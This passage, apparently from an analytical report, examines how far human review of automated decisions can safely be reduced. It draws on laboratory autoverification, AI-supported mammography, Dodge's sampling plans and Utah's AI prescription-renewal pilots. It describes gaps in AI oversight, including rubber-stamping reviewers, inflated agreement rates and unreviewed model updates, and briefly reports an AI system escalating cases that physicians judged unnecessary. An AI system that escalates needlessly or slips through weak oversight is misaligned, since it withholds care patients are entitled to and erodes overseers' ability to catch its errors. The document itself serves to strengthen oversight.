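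The fourth rule, known as a delta check, needs a limit for "too much". Gao and colleagues used the reference change value, the smallest change that normal variation is unlikely to explain:

reference change value = √2 × 1.96 × √(A² + B²)

A is the typical percentage variation of the measurement itself, and B is the normal percentage variation within one person. For TSH, A is 7.1% and B is 21.2%, so the limit is about 62%. A rise from 2 to 3 (50%) passes, but a rise from 2 to 4 (100%) does not.

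In the first three months, 75.2% of 57,488 specimens passed every rule. After the laboratory relaxed some ranges that had held too many results, 77.8% passed, and the median time to a result fell from 122 minutes to 89. Of the specimens held after this change, the range rule accounted for 70% and the delta check for 26%. Contradictory results made up only 0.4%, but they include errors in which each value looks normal on its own.

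To test the system, two senior technologists checked a random 151 of the 4,540 specimens it had passed in a trial run, and found none they would have held. The formula for a clean sample puts the share they would have held below about 2%, so up to 89 of the 4,540 could still have needed a closer look.

A much larger check did find some. In *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had experts read 20,996 randomly chosen reports from 20 Chinese laboratories and compared the experts' judgments with two sets of rules.

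| | Older, stricter rules | Newer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released unseen | 49.5% | 73.9% |
| Missed, of the 1,808 reports experts would have held | 203 (11%) | 442 (24%) |
| Share of released reports that experts would have held | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Share of held reports that experts would have passed | 85% | 75% |

The newer rules released 5,117 more reports than the older rules, and experts would have held 239 (4.7%) of the additional reports. That is more than twice the rate among reports the older rules released, though the difference is harder to see in the newer rules' overall rate of 2.8%. Experts hold a report when they want to look into it, so many of the 442 released reports they would have held may have been correct.

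A Croatian study found less disagreement with automated release. Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić (2024), in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, examined 246,579 test results, of which 80.66% met the rules for release. Specialists disagreed with the release of only 45, and the study's risk analysis rated none of these as a danger to patients. Part of the difference from the Chinese study comes from counting single results instead of whole reports. But even if all 45 came from different reports, they would affect only 0.2% of the 23,633 reports, about a fifteenth of the Chinese rate. The two studies used different rules and different experts, so a laboratory can't assume that either figure applies to its own system.

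The share released without human review also depends on the unit counted. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the software released 71.1% of tests but only 21% of tubes, presumably because a person must review a tube if any of its tests is held. A clinic whose patients each renew five drugs would find a similar gap between the share of renewals and the share of patients that no one reviews.

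Small differences in a rule's wording also affect how many decisions a person sees. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, which concerns a blood test for diabetes, tried two definitions of a suspicious change since the last result. A relative change of more than 8.5% held 1.2% of results for review, while an absolute change of more than 0.5 points held 4.6%.

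A rule can also stop working without anyone noticing. Titus (2022), in the trade magazine CAP TODAY, describes a case at the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which tests about 8,000 specimens a day. One of the laboratory's rules held certain results when red blood cells had burst in the sample. After the laboratory replaced some equipment, a new instrument sent a different message for burst cells, and for three tests the software didn't recognise it. Results that the software should have held went out until an alert technologist noticed one.

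Laboratories can test rules with simulated results, as Gao and colleagues did with 503 invented cases, but a simulation that used the old message would have missed Mayo's problem. Darci Block, who helps direct the laboratory, says that running real samples through the whole system would have revealed it. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* call for laboratories to check every rule before use and to release no results to patients in the meantime. The clinic should also count each week how many renewals each rule holds. If the missing-test rule usually holds ten and suddenly holds none, it has probably stopped working.

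### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to choose which mammograms get a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Examinations the program failed to score went through standard double reading.

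The radiologists could see the score from the start. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to display the marks only after reading the images without them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, 2026) reports the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

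| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better measure of what screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but did not show that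 it was better.

It is unclear how much of the extra detection came from the choice between one reader and two, because the radiologists also had the scores and the marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, so that they would look harder where cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms where it was unlikely. The radiologists had instructions to call back women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

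In MASAI, at least one radiologist also read every mammogram. The score decided who got a second reader, so the trial supports using fewer readers for low-risk cases but provides little evidence about removing the last one. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, provides some. Radiologists and an AI system assessed the same women, and according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04. The clinic's choice is closer to using the AI alone, since nobody reads a renewal that no rule flags.

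### Errors that trigger nothing

A rule can flag an error only if the error affects something the rule checks. In a laboratory error called "wrong blood in tube", for example, the blood comes from a different patient from the one named on the label. The analyser measures it correctly, and the values may be ordinary. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000 samples, probably an underestimate, and notes that delta checks and human validation have had limited success in finding these errors. If that rate applied in Beijing, about 57 of the 57,488 specimens would have come from the wrong person. A delta check would catch one only if the patient named on the label had a recent result that was very different.

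The mammography scores have a similar gap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of an AI model to past examinations in Norway. The older version, apparently the one used in MASAI, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of those that later appeared as interval cancers. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the screening-detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers grow after the examination, so there is nothing to flag. Even so, the update improved flagging only for cancers that radiologists were already finding. A vendor who tests a trigger only on errors that reviewers caught may likewise report an improvement that does not extend to the errors they missed.

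The clinic can find out what its rules pass over only by reading some of the renewals they didn't flag. Suppose the rules flag 200 renewals, and the clinician reads them all and finds 10 errors. She also reads a random 180 of the other 1,800 and finds one. Each renewal in that sample represents ten, so

estimated errors = 10 + 1 × (1,800 / 180) = 20

This assumes that she misses nothing. If she recognises 80% of the errors in both groups, the estimate rises to 25.

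The 10 errors in the flagged group are a full count, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the single error found in the sample. If the 1,800 unflagged renewals contain exactly 10 errors, the estimate depends heavily on which renewals are sampled.

| Errors in the random 180 | Chance | Estimated errors in all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 10 |
| 1 | 39% | 20 |
| 2 | 19% | 30 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 40 or more |

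With one error found in 180 unflagged renewals, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.01% to 3.1%, or up to about 55 errors in all 1,800 unflagged renewals. The month's true total could be from 11 to about 65 errors, so the rules might have flagged 91% of them or only 15%. After a year at the same rates, with 12 errors found in 2,160 unflagged renewals, the range for the total narrows to about 15 to 27 errors a month.

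These 380 readings take 32 hours. A simple random sample of 380 would estimate the total about as precisely, but it would contain only about four errors instead of 11. Reading all the flagged cases and sampling the rest is therefore a better use of the time if the clinic wants both to correct errors and to measure them. The random part takes 15 hours a month and usually finds one error or none, but without it the clinic would know only that its rules had found 10 errors and could not estimate how many they had missed.

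The random part also helps find only errors that a reviewer can recognise. A technologist who checks a sample of released results sees the same ordinary values as the software, and can't tell when the blood came from the wrong person. In the clinic, the clinician should check the sampled renewals against the original test reports, not just the summary the system used, and without knowing whether a rule flagged them.

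### Before release or afterwards

Ballerini counts a person as "in the loop" only if that person decides before an output becomes final, and doesn't regard reviewing outputs afterwards as effective oversight. This standard is too strict when the purpose of review is measurement, since it hardly matters then whether the clinician reads a renewal today or next week, although the delay can matter a lot when the purpose is correction.

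Careful review before release stops a share d of the errors it covers, 80% in the clinic. Retrospective review achieves less, for two reasons. Let h be the share of the harm that is still avoidable when the clinician reads the renewal, and a the share of recognised errors that she goes on to undo. The share of the harm that she prevents is then

d × h × a

If half the harm is still avoidable and she undoes nine errors in ten, this is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. Retrospective review would do less than half as much good for the same five minutes.

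The value of h depends on the drug. Levothyroxine, the usual tablet for an underactive thyroid, has a half-life of about 7 days according to Gao and colleagues, so its blood level changes slowly. A week on a slightly wrong dose will probably do the patient little harm, so h is close to 1. A patient with failing kidneys who takes too much of a blood thinner could bleed within days. For a three-month injection, h falls sharply as soon as the nurse gives it.

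The reviewer's reluctance to undo a completed decision lowers a. Before release, she can correct a wrong dose on the screen. A week later, she must telephone the pharmacy, explain the mistake to a patient who has already taken some of the tablets, and perhaps admit that the clinic was at fault. People also tend to leave things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. She may therefore accept a doubtful renewal that she would have stopped before release. None of the studies cited here measured how often this happens, so the 90% above is a guess.

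The same reluctance can distort measurement. If recording an error obliges the clinician to make an awkward phone call, she has a reason to record the renewal as correct, and the clinic will underestimate its error rate. The clinic could ask her separately whether she would have approved the renewal and what should happen now. A colleague could then make the calls.

Review before release delays correct decisions along with wrong ones. If the clinic held all 2,000 renewals, 1,980 patients would wait for a correct prescription while the clinician looked for 20 errors. The wait is harmless for someone with two weeks of tablets left, but someone who took her last blood thinner this morning could miss doses, which can cause a stroke. For such patients, the clinic could set a review deadline of a few hours or have a clinician approve a few days' supply while the full renewal waits.

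### Dividing the readings by harm and reversibility

The clinic can now decide how to use the 380 readings. Blood thinners can do severe harm within days, so the clinician reads all 100 blood-thinner decisions before release. Forty renewals are for thyroid tablets with no recent blood test. Errors there would matter if they continued for months, but correcting the dose repairs most of the damage. She therefore reads all 40 within a week of release, so no patient has to wait. Another 60 are refusals, low-confidence decisions and queries from patients or pharmacists. She reads these the same day, before the decision takes effect. She reads a random tenth of the remaining 1,800 within a week.

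| Group | Renewals | Wrong | Read | When | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | 100 | 2 | 100 | Before release | 1.6 |
| Thyroid tablets without a recent test | 40 | 2 | 40 | Within a week after | 1.6 |
| Refusals, low confidence, queries | 60 | 6 | 60 | Before release | 4.8 |
| All others | 1,800 | 10 | 180 | Within a week after | 0.8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 20 | 380 | | 8.8 |

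Reviewing a random sample of the same size would catch about 3 errors, with a 15% chance of catching the serious one. This allocation catches almost 9 errors, with an 80% chance of catching the serious one. Careful full review has the same chance of catching the serious error and would catch 16 errors in total, but it takes five times as long.

The 80% chance depends on the serious error always being among the blood thinners. If it occurred each month among the 1,800 other renewals instead, the clinician would have only an 8% chance of catching it each month, the same as with any careful 10% sample. Once she caught one, the clinic could add the drug involved to the first group.

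If the clinician has only 17 hours, reading the 200 flagged renewals leaves no time for the random sample. The clinic could read 40 random renewals instead of the 40 for thyroid tablets, but it would catch between one and two fewer errors a month. One month's sample of 40 with no errors would only show that the error rate among the renewals no rule selects is below about 7%, but a year of such samples would lower that limit to 0.6%.

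## Moving from full review to sampling, and back

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one after another. It has three steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, picked at random.
3. At the first defective item, go back to step 1.

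Inspectors who follow it do more work when quality is poor and less when it is good, and nobody has to know the error rate in advance. Over the long run, the average share of items they inspect is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − e)^i)

The term (1 − e)^i is the chance that i items in a row are sound, which determines how soon the inspectors can leave step 1. If the clinic set i at 250 and f at 10%, the chance of 250 renewals in a row without an error would be only 8%, and the clinician would review about 58% of all renewals.

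This assumes she catches every error. She catches 80%, so e × d replaces e, and the share falls to 45%. If she took only a quick look at each renewal and caught 30%, it would fall to 19%. Reviewers who miss more errors record longer clean runs, so under this plan the clinicians who miss the most errors review the fewest renewals.

The next table shows what happens at other error rates if the review is careful. The last column is for a clinic that moves to a 10% sample and stays there.

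| Error rate | Share reviewed under Dodge's plan | Errors escaped per month | Errors escaped with a fixed 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 23% | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 45% | 12.8 | 18.4 |
| 2% | 86% | 12.4 | 36.8 |
| 3% | 98% | 13.0 | 55.2 |

The plan is most useful when the system gets worse. If the error rate rose to 3% while the clinician was sampling, she would catch the first error after an average of about 420 renewals, or six days, and return to full review.

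She would also return to full review when the error rate hadn't changed. At a steady 1%, she would catch an error in the sample about once every 1,250 renewals, then need about 800 renewals under full review to get 250 clean ones in a row. She would switch back and forth roughly once a month, reading about 100 renewals on some working days and ten on others. As Deming's argument implies, these returns catch errors but don't respond to any new problem. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey published a variant in which inspectors return to full review only if they find a second defect soon after the first. If "soon" meant within 50 sampled renewals, a caught error would lead to full review about a third of the time at an error rate of 1%, and 70% of the time at 3%.

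### Utah's phases

Utah is testing a stepwise reduction in review with real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to suspend certain rules for a trial period, normally 12 months. Doctronic, which offers medical advice through an AI system, has such an agreement for renewing prescriptions that a licensed clinician wrote earlier. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The original list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

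The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. It has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself, and physicians review every one afterwards.
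3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

Press accounts often describe the first phase differently from the contract. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system handles that class alone. The contract counts 250 patients across all classes and then requires the second phase. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so a per-class count would require at least 2,250 reviews before the system handled all of them alone. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, physicians might see little more than one patient per drug on average, and many drugs would have none because more patients would be taking the popular ones.

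According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary, Legion Health's agreement covers a narrower group of drugs, maintenance medication for conditions such as depression and anxiety. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before release, and the system passes if the physician agrees with it on more than 98% of them. Physicians then review the next 1,000 retrospectively, with a pass mark above 99%. After that, the pilot moves to a random sample each month. In every phase, the system must hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect.

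The third company, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. Its system examines photographs of a patient's face and writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes review before release for the first 100 patients, weekly retrospective review for the next 400, and then a monthly check of at least 10%. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that Nolla's agreement requires two physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients.

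| Pilot | Review of every case before release | Retrospective review of every case | Sampling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | At least 100 patients, two physicians each | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

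All three resemble Dodge's plan without its third step. They also allow some errors in the first stage, where Dodge's plan requires an unbroken run of sound items. Allowing some errors is reasonable in medicine, because physicians may disagree with a decision that isn't wrong, but someone then has to decide how many disagreements are too many.

### What the pass marks let through

Doctronic's contract requires the company to measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the system and what share of requests the system approves, but it sets no required level for either. The pilot moves from one phase to the next based on the number of patients. State officials have since added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but they also gave no figure.

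Legion's thresholds are more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, which allows at most 4 disagreements, and more than 99% on 1,000, which allows at most 9. The table gives the chance of passing for systems with different true disagreement rates, meaning the rate at which physicians would disagree with the system over a very large number of requests.

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
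|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | almost never | almost never |

A system with a true rate of 3%, one and a half times what the first mark seems to allow, passes the first stage about one time in eight. The second stage would almost certainly stop it, but only after it had sent out renewals that physicians had not yet read. In 1,000 requests, physicians would later object to about 30 of its renewals or refusals. The first stage is too small to protect patients very well in the second, and doubling it to 500 requests would help. A system could then pass with at most 9 disagreements, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about one time in 14.

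Whether a system meets these marks also depends on how well the physicians review its decisions. Suppose a system gets 3% of renewals wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors disagrees with 2.4% of its decisions, so the system has a 28% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. A quick reviewer who catches 30% of errors disagrees with only 0.9%, and the same system has a better than even chance of passing both stages. Legion's 99% therefore means little unless the state also asks for seeded cases.

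### Doctronic's results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results the state released after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient might need a blood test. Physicians thought this caution was justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in 31%.

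Both of Doctronic's published agreement rates, this 91% and a later 97%, fall short of the 98% that Legion must exceed. The two companies' drugs and patients differ, and a physician who disagrees because they would have preferred a blood test first is not necessarily correcting a mistake. But a state that sets a 98% minimum for one pilot should explain what rate it would accept in the other.

Combining the two kinds of decision gives a lower figure. Of 100 cases, physicians would agree with about 85 of the system's decisions, about 65 of them renewals and 19 escalations. The system can also raise its agreement on renewals by escalating more. If it had escalated ten more doubtful cases, including four of the six or seven renewals that physicians disputed, agreement on the remaining renewals would have risen to 96%. Those patients would be safer, but physicians would have more cases to read.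 An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of cases escalated.

The seriousness of the disagreements matters as well. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale, and that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Later figures are less reassuring. They come from data that Doctronic gave the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relates that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety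 concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

Completed renewals are therefore at most 26% of requests, although the system recommends renewal 72% of the time. Presumably many requests never reached a recommendation, because the drug wasn't on the list, the identity check failed or the patient gave up. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is fewer than 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample in the third phase would contain only three to seven renewals a month, far too few to measure an error rate.

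The pilot does not seem to have got that far. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, October 2026), a Hungarian news article, still described a physician approving every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy. The article repeats the five-month results, so its account of the current phase may be no newer than those results. If it is right, the state may have extended full review beyond the contract's minimum, as the contract allows, or the pilot may not yet have reached 250 patients by the state's count.

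### Two physicians, three agreement rates

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with physicians. This higher figure appears to count a renewal as agreed if either of two physicians accepted it. The 13 flagged renewals fit this interpretation. If they are the remaining 3%, physicians reviewed about 430 renewals in all, consistent with a total below 600.

The rise from 91% to 97% could happen without any change in the system. Suppose two physicians read the same 100 renewals and each objects to 9, but both object to only 3 of the same renewals.

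| | Second physician accepts | Second physician objects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 85 | 6 |
| First physician objects | 6 | 3 |

The first physician agrees with the system on 91 of 100 renewals. If a second physician reviews only the 9 disputed ones and sides with the system on 6, the agreement rate rises to 97%. The rate can't fall, because nobody rechecks the 91 renewals that the first physician accepted. Even if the second physician decided each of the 9 cases by tossing a coin, the rate would rise to an average of 95.5%. If a renewal counted as agreed only when both physicians accepted it, as in the first stage of Nolla's pilot, the rate would be 85%.

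A second look at disputed cases can show that an objection was mistaken and spare a patient a needless delay. In the clinic, though, it would also let more wrong renewals go out. The clinician rejects 16 of the 20 wrong renewals. If a colleague with the same 80% detection rate, whose misses were unrelated to hers, had to confirm each rejection, the two would stop only 12.8 on average, and the 4 she missed would still go out.

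Doctronic's proposal to the state, which is part of the contract, relies on the same kind of one-sided check. It cites the company's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. Experts then reviewed cases where the two differed and judged the system better in 36.1% of them. That review could not show how often the system and the clinician had agreed on a wrong diagnosis. The study also reported 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, well above the 91% that physicians reported for renewals in Utah, though the tasks were different.

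The invented table has another odd feature. The physicians agree with each other on 88 renewals, fewer than the 91 on which each agrees with the system. Much of even that agreement could be chance, because both accept most renewals. Two people who each objected to a random 9% would agree 83.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

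Agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. If Utah's physicians differed from one another this much, an agreement rate above 98% would be suspicious. A system can hardly agree with independent physicians more often than they agree with one another, unless it predicts their consensus better than they do or the physicians are deferring to it.

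To find out, the pilots would also need a second physician to read a random share of the accepted renewals without knowing the first physician's decision, and ideally before seeing the system's recommendation. In Utah, the physicians review a recommendation the system has already made, and Nonalgorithmic describes them as Doctronic's own physicians. That gives the company an interest in their answers. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are now helping the state review the results. For Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews.

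Even independent physicians can't catch an error if they don't see the information that would reveal it. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found nothing in the public material showing that Doctronic's system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. The contract requires the system to ask whether the patient has completed the appropriate tests and to check a national prescription database for a newer dose. A patient on a blood thinner could truthfully answer that she had a kidney test last month without knowing that the result was bad. If the reviewing physician sees only that answer, he will probably agree with the renewal, and it will count as a success in the agreement rate.

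### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that each renewal is a new clinical decision, so someone must check whether the dose still fits, whether side effects or interactions have appeared and whether the drug still works. Patients whose prescriptions continue without these checks may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

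State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because it was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviewed every renewal before release. Several medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand, and the system had to ask about side effects, interactions and allergies in every phase. Patients would still have to see a clinician at regular intervals. The officials offered to review the data with the board.

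The officials also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, which they thought contrary to the purpose of Utah's open-meetings law. The board then ratified the letter unanimously in a meeting, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board to express concern about the pilot and urge board members to press for physician oversight.

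The state's reply answers the objection for the first phase. It is much weaker for the third, which the board had most reason to worry about, because a physician would then see at most one renewal in ten. The board's argument also has a gap. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and if that is common in Utah, the system's questions may be more thorough than what patients get now. Neither side provided data on how many renewals human physicians get wrong. Without that, the pilot can show how often the system and its reviewers agree, but not whether patients would be safer with the system than with their usual doctor.

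The dispute changed later pilots. The state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Nolla met the board before its own approval. August AI, another company with a renewal pilot, and Expect Fitness, which offers pelvic-floor therapy, both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI's planned move from review before release to retrospective review. Requiring written approval makes an official look at the results and take responsibility for the step, which a patient-count threshold does not, but it still doesn't specify what result would be good enough.

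### No rule for going back

Doctronic's contract has no rule that returns the pilot to full review after errors or a change to the model. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and it can void the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either party can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. These powers are strong, but they depend on officials noticing a problem, probably from the same small monthly sample, and deciding to act. The state's summary of Legion's agreement lists a pass mark for each reduction in review but no result that would reverse one. HealthDay's account of the newer pilots also describes only steps towards less review.

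The omission matters most for updates. The contract's safety plan includes regular revisions to the system's clinical guidelines and "feedback loops" that feed patients' outcomes into its training. A physician could therefore approve 250 patients' renewals from one version of the system, while a later version handled every patient after them. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, has warned about vendors that change a tool after a health-care provider has adopted it.

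Under the contract, pharmacists and patients can also ask for a physician at any time, and a second language model checks every conversation. But these safeguards would not reliably stop the renewal of a blood thinner at an outdated dose.

### How hospitals release trainees

Hospitals have long reduced their supervision of doctors in training in steps. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits specialist training in the United States, distinguishes three levels. In direct supervision the supervisor is present or watching, in indirect supervision the supervisor is available to help, and in oversight the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. Utah's first two phases correspond roughly to direct supervision and oversight.

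Medical trainees earn independence one task at a time. In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide how far to trust a trainee to work alone on each professional activity, such as admitting a patient or performing a particular procedure. A resident may manage routine diabetes without supervision but still need a senior colleague in the room for a lumbar puncture. Doctronic's contract treats almost 200 drugs as a single activity. By the standard applied to trainees, 250 good renewals, perhaps mostly for blood pressure tablets and antidepressants, would not justify letting the system renew blood thinners unsupervised.

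Supervisors also judge whether a trainee knows when to ask for help. In Utah, the nearest equivalent is the share of escalations that physicians find excessive. That share is 31%, which is a nuisance, but the dangerous failure is recommending a renewal that the system should have escalated. Physicians can find these failures only by reviewing the renewals it recommended.

An AI system differs from a trainee in two ways. A trainee who misunderstands a drug harms only the patients she treats, while an AI system repeats the mistake for every patient on that drug. An AI system can also change overnight, when its vendor updates the model. Reviewers who continue to sample 5–10% of decisions after an update are relying on the old model's record to judge the new one. A hospital would not give a new resident the same independence as the resident she replaced.

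### A rule the clinic could write down

The clinic can set its conditions before the first renewal, before anyone has an interest in the result. It starts with full review for a month. Suppose it will accept an error rate of up to 2%, after allowing for the 20% of errors the clinician misses. By the confidence-limit method described earlier, the system then passes if she catches no more than 22 errors in the 2,000 renewals. A system with an error rate of 1% would pass about 94% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% less than 5% of the time. This test distinguishes acceptable systems from unacceptable ones much better than a test on 250 patients, and it takes no more than the 167 hours the clinic would spend on full review anyway.

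A pass applies to ordinary drugs only. The 100 monthly blood-thinner renewals stay under review before release, because serious errors are too rare for any affordable number of readings to show that they had stopped. For the rest, the clinic moves to a sample and writes down what will end it:

1. One serious error found in the sample, or reported by a patient or pharmacist, returns all renewals of that drug to review before release until someone has found and fixed the cause.
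2. An alarm on the CUSUM chart returns all renewals to full review.
3. A fall in the clinician's detection rate on seeded cases stops the clinic from counting her recent clean readings as evidence, and someone else rereads a part of them.
4. An update to the model, or to the records it draws on, returns all renewals to full review for the next 500.

The fourth rule needs its own pass mark. If the error rate is still 1%, the clinician will catch an average of 4 errors in the 500, and if it has risen to 3%, she will catch an average of 12. If the clinic returns to sampling when she catches 7 or fewer, it will do so about 95% of the time when the update left the error rate unchanged and about 9% of the time when the update tripled it. The test takes 42 hours of review over about a week.

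Requiring 250 correct renewals in a row, following Dodge's rule, would be stricter than the clinic needs. A system with a 1% error rate would usually fail at the first attempt, and the clinician would spend most of her time requalifying it even though it had not changed. Dodge's rule suits a system whose errors are very rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer would have an 82% chance of getting through 250 renewals without catching an error.

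If the vendor updated its model every month, the clinic would spend 42 hours on each update, a quarter of the work of permanent full review. The clinic could reasonably ask for fewer, larger updates, or for the right to stay on an old version until it has time to test the new one. It also has to know when an update has happened. If the vendor won't promise to announce updates, the clinic can run the same 100 old renewals through the system every week and compare the answers. Language models often vary a little from one run to the next, so a single changed answer means nothing, but a sudden jump in the number of changed answers is a reason to return to full review.

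## Where the law requires a person to review each decision

The clinic's written rule lets its clinician read fewer renewals once the results are good enough. Some laws forbid this for certain decisions, however good the results are. Other laws let an organisation leave decisions unread but give the people affected extra rights, and a few rules set the percentage of decisions a person must review.

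| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, on health insurers | A qualified professional decides every refusal on medical grounds | In force since January 2025 |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | A licensed professional approves every treatment plan that AI drafts | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
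| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No rate, but limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means | In force, with amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No rate, but safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026, with the regulator's guidance still in draft |
| California's rules on automated decision-making | No rate, but notice, an opt-out and an explanation | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
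| EU AI Act, rest of Article 14 | Effective oversight, with no rate | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US state rules on nurse practitioners' charts | A physician reviews a set share, often 10% or 20% | In force in some states |

### Refusals of care

SB 1120 governs how California's health insurers decide whether care is medically necessary. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), no AI system, algorithm or other software tool may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also give the provider the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for a refusal.

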